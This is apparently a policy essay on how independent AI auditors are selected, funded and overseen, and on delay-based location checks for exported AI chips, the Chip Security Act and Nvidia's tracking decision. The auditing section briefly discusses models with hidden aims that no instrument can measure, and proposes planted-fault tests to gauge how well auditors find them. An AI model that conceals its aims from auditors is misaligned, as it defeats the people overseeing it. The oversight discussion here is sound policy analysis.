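| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | US company accounts since 2002 | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The lab | The lab, which also approves each person | The company's independent directors | A random draw |
| Who pays | No fee; the lab supplies model use | No fee; the lab covers computing | The company | A central pool |
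| Who can redact | The lab | The lab, on request | Not the company | Not the plant |
| Who rechecks | No set body | No set body | A national oversight board | Independent engineers |

A pure lottery would suit AI labs badly because there are few frontier labs and few capable auditors, and a new team needs weeks to learn a lab's systems. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a financial tie to the lab, and draw one from the rest for a three-year term. It could then draw a second team for a short recheck. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the lab has much the same conflict of interest as one who hopes for another contract.

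Auditors that refuse payment from the labs, as METR and Transluce have done, protect their independence but depend on donors, who may lose interest or have views of their own. A levy on the labs would be a steadier source of funding, though the labs should have no say in how the money is spent. METR's autumn assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. At an assumed cost of $600,000 per person per year, a levy of 0.1% on the $65 billion of annual revenue that Anthropic was heading for in August would pay for more than 100 people all year, so money is not the main obstacle.

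Redaction is the hardest choice because Anthropic's reason for it may be right. A law could let a company remove secrets from the public version of a report but not from the regulator's. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A technically trained official could settle disputes over what counts as a secret. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the company showed that the information was still dangerous. Methods in this field become outdated quickly, so many secrets would no longer need protection by then, and readers could check whether the auditor had judged well.

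The last task is to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Inspectors in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but no instrument measures a model's hidden aims. The nearest substitute is for inspectors to plant faults in some models, give them to the auditor along with the real one, and publish the share of planted faults it finds. An auditor that finds three in ten may still be worth hiring, but a clean report from it would not prove that a model is safe.

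## Location checks on exported AI chips

Checking an AI chip's location should be easier than checking a model's goals. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Such a check would cost little to run. Chip makers' trade associations still spent more than a year opposing a proposed law that would require location checks, and Nvidia, the largest chip maker, did not announce until November 2026 that it would impose them on some customers.

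### Timing a chip's reply

Smuggled chips often leave the United States legally. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, says a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Satellite positioning is little help in tracking them because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

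Delay-based location verification uses the data centre's network connection instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key, which proves the chip's identity, and sends it back. The server times the exchange. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because numbers are never reused.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 3,000 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to about 2,000 km for a chip connected that way. The true distance is normally shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

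The difference between the two limits can matter. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the buyer is allowed to keep the chip in Malaysia. Shenzhen, where street vendors have sold restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,500 km away. A reply within 20 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen if the signal went by fibre, but not if a smuggler set up a radio link, which is nearly as fast as light. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 750 km away in either case. The landmarks therefore need to be near the data centres they check.

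Artificial delays slow a chip's reply, as do proxies and private networks that send traffic through other computers, so these methods would make a chip in Shenzhen seem even farther from Kuala Lumpur. CSIS reports that critics warn smugglers could use them to fool the check. The methods could mislead a system that estimates a chip's exact position from several delays, but not one that checks only whether the chip is close enough. Stealing the secret key would be much harder but would work better, because a cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

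### What the delay cannot show

The check can identify a chip's region but not its building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time.

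The delay also does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or, through a rental contract, by a Chinese military contractor. It would pass a location check either way, so stopping that kind of evasion requires separate rules on renting out computing power.

It is also hard to tell why a chip has not responded to a location check. Big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and some data centres stay off the internet for security. Suppose that, of 100,000 exported chips, owners have switched off 2,000 for legitimate reasons and smugglers have taken and disconnected 500. Four in five of the unresponsive chips would then not have been smuggled. A list of those 2,500 chips would still help inspectors, who would otherwise have to search all 100,000, but a missing response would be a poor reason to punish an owner automatically.

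### Why the cost of the check does not explain the resistance

IAPS estimated that the firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million. The check would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A 2025 forecast put Nvidia's possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. At that rate, a little over two hours of sales would cover the largest server network for a year.

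Other costs are harder to estimate. Companies would need staff to follow up failed checks and deal with auditors. The check probably doesn't need new hardware, which would make it far more expensive. A major design change takes two to three years and designing a leading chip costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS. Researchers have demonstrated the check on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's own documents show that the necessary key is already in its processors. The institute is not a neutral source on AI rules and gives money to Transformer's publisher, but the demonstration supports Petrie's claim.

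CSIS says that chip makers worry more about losing foreign buyers' trust than about the technical cost. If location checks drove away 1% of $50 billion in sales, Nvidia would lose $500 million a year, 40 times the cost of the largest server network. This estimate is rough, because the check mainly concerns chips sold outside China, and US export rules blocked many of the Chinese sales anyway. But buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might also hesitate over a chip that reports to an American company.

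Companies may also resist location checks because they make money from diverted chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. The fund also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because smuggling is profitable. Nvidia would lose less from an end to smuggling than those figures suggest, because when chips are scarce, it can sell the ones smugglers would have bought to other customers.

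Chip makers may also fear that location checks would lead to stricter demands. The first version of the Chip Security Act also ordered a study of stronger devices, which could include ones that slow a chip down. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to prove that it had one before it could connect, according to Newsroom America.

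### From the first bill to the committee vote

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the same month as the House bill. It would have given chip makers 180 days from enactment to start checking locations. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

On 21 July, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. They said that nobody had tested the technology at global scale or against determined opponents. Instead of a legal requirement, they proposed more money for export enforcement and a feasibility review led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body. They set no deadline for the review and did not say what result would satisfy them, which makes their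 offer of an alternative less encouraging than such offers usually are.

Ten days later, China's internet regulator, citing claims by American experts, announced that it was questioning Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia responded that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

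Nvidia's statement was a fair argument against kill switches, but not against the Chip Security Act, which did not require them. According to the text quoted by the Action Fund, nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. Nvidia conceded that optional software under the user's control was not a backdoor. It was writing partly for customers in China, who had just heard their government suggest that Nvidia's chips were spying on them. The episode gives some support to the objection about trust, since American talk about tracking had caused Nvidia trouble abroad before any law passed.

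By December 2025 Nvidia had built its own location check. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) describes optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips' performance, and that could also work out which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia, which called the product Fleet Intelligence, confirmed the location feature to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

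Google was tracking the locations of its own AI chips before Nvidia tracked any, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters in 2025. This weakens any claim that tracking is impossible, although Google's chips were in its own data centres and it had no foreign buyer to reassure.

In its March 2026 statement against the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that the required mechanisms could undermine trust in American chips. It offered to explore other approaches with Congress but named none. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still passed the bill unanimously that month. Shipment-tracking companies, which stood to profit from location checks, supported them.

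In July, congressional leaders moved the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing objected, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

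Nvidia never openly opposed the Chip Security Act, but it lobbied hard on related bills. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and in 2025 Nvidia helped get it removed from that year's defence bill. The act's Republican sponsor, Jim Banks, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on that fight. The same sum would pay for 200 landmark servers for a year. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies were asking the White House to soften or remove chip provisions in the new defence bill. If that report is right, industry pressure continued until shortly before the scandal.

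### Foster's account and the Megaspeed scandal

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly, saying instead that governments and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion" of its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That reply is hard to reconcile with fierce resistance to tracking, because if smuggling were that small, Nvidia would lose few sales by stopping it.

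On 12 November the magazine published Foster's account, in which Nvidia privately agreed that it could track its chips. Only Foster has described these conversations, and he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. Even if he is right, the SIA may have had honest doubts, because it also represents smaller companies whose chips may lack the features Nvidia could build on.

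Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day the article appeared. News outlets had reported that he had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips into China. American officials reportedly suspected that she was a Chinese spy. Nobody has proved the smuggling or spying allegations. Megaspeed says the reports lack verifiable evidence, and Huang told senators that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

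The affair mattered to the dispute because it put smuggling on front pages and brought Huang before Congress. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, including a licence requirement for exporting such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion.

### Nvidia's new requirement

On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use this free tool to prove the location and identity of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites and to appoint a chief compliance officer.

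The announcement left out much of what would make the requirement effective. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken into China in 2024 alone. It relies on signed reports that Nvidia says work only on its two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it may not cover many older chips abroad.

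In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia had declined to describe the technology that way a year earlier, and again in October. During the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

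Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills to the defence bill shortly before the hearing began. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. One of the other two bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both that bill and the location-check bill become law, location checks will matter more, because Chinese buyers who can't get those chips legally will have more reason to buy them from smugglers.

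### How the bill changed

The table, based on Rehman's comparison of the two texts, shows what the House committee changed.

| Requirement | May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First checks on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
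| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Under the committee's version, stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. The longer deadline for the first checks is easier to defend. IAPS thought the system might take as little as six months to set up, so the original version left almost no time for setbacks. The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines, though.

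The choice of method matters more than the extra six months. The committee's version allows inspections or company certificates as well as signals, so a data centre that stays offline for security could comply. This answers one of the associations' better objections. But the Commerce Department could also accept these weaker methods from data centres with a working internet connection.

Certificates depend on the honesty of the company that signs them. To be reliable, inspections must be unannounced and include testing the chips, since smugglers can leave replicas in place of real ones. If replicas had replaced one chip in ten at a large site, an unannounced inspector who tested 50 chips at random would miss every replica only about once in 200 visits. If they had replaced one chip in a hundred, the inspector would miss them all three times in five. Signal-based checks could cover every connected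 chip each day, and CSET's September 2026 study found them the most cost-effective of the three methods.

A good rule would require signals wherever a data centre is online and reserve surprise inspections for the rest. It is unclear whether the defence bill will do this. Faisal describes its provision as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and the "or" could let everyone use the weaker methods.

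### The security and trust objections

The security objection is that any software that reports to an outside server gives attackers another way in. The Action Fund replies that the check would use channels that data centres already use to prove that their chips run approved software, and would not read the user's data. That makes it much safer than the Clipper Chip, the 1990s encryption device with a government backdoor, to which Nvidia compared kill switches. But existing channels can have flaws too. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Fleet Intelligence's software is open source, which lets outside experts look for flaws. The software for a required location check should be at least as open.

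The privacy objection is stronger than the bill's supporters admit. The Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Rehman notes that the committee's version also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty. A foreign government might reasonably dislike that for the same reason. Congress could meet part of the objection by limiting who may see the record and how long the department keeps it.

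As an example of lost trust, CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because they worry about US control through the software. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a country can often buy a European fighter instead, while Chinese chip makers are still well behind Nvidia in quality and can't produce enough to replace it. The risk of losing buyers would grow as Chinese chip makers caught up.

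Supporters reply that location checks could increase exports, because a government that can't tell where chips go has to restrict sales across whole regions. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained to CRN that the new licence rules were burdening honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped those customers get approval. One seller's view proves little about the whole market, but it suggests that some buyers will accept tracking if the alternative is no chips.

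Nvidia's requirement could provide better evidence about the trust objection. The objection will look sound if foreign neoclouds reduce their orders while similar customers that Nvidia does not track keep buying. But the results will be hard to interpret, because the licence rules changed in the same month and AI chips are so scarce that losing a few buyers might not visibly reduce Nvidia's sales.

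### What moved Nvidia

The timing suggests that the scandal at least hastened Nvidia's decision. In October the company was calling diversion insignificant. By the end of November, when its chief executive was about to face hostile senators, it had announced tracking for foreign neoclouds. Enron's collapse likewise led within months to an audit reform that accounting firms had resisted for years.

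But the scandal can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia had built Fleet Intelligence a year earlier. By 6 November, before Huang resigned, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Scrutiny of Chinese smuggling was already growing, so the scandal may have widened a policy that Nvidia had begun for other reasons.

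The threat of a law would have had a similar effect. Suppose Nvidia expected location checks to reduce its sales by $500 million a year. If the bill had a 20% chance of passing, holding out would save Nvidia an expected $400 million a year. If the chance rose to 90%, holding out would save only $50 million, and adopting the checks early might earn enough goodwill in Congress to make up for that loss. The bill had been in the defence package since July, long before Huang's resignation, though the scandal probably made it more likely to pass.

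Nvidia's commercial interests had changed too. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips, which are a generation older than Blackwell, to China. It had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although it still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. It so had less to lose from offending Chinese buyers than in 2025, when some expected sales of $50 billion. The government's new licence rules also gave it a reason to show that its Southeast Asian customers were trustworthy, by making unverified customers harder to supply.

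All three causes probably contributed, but the public record can't show how much each did. Internal documents could show when Nvidia decided to require tracking. A plan from the summer would point to the threat of law or to commercial interest, while one first drafted after 12 November would point to the scandal. Scott told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

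AMD's behaviour would also help show why Nvidia acted, since AMD sells competing chips under the same export rules but has had no comparable scandal. If AMD imposes a similar requirement before any law does, the scandal at Nvidia will look less important. Waiting for the law would suggest the scandal mattered more, although AMD could also wait because it has fewer foreign customers to track. The clearest test of Nvidia's commercial interest would come if Congress dropped location checks from the defence bill and public attention moved on. If Nvidia found tracking useful for winning licences, it would still set a starting date and cut off customers who refused. If it had acted under pressure, it would probably leave both undecided.
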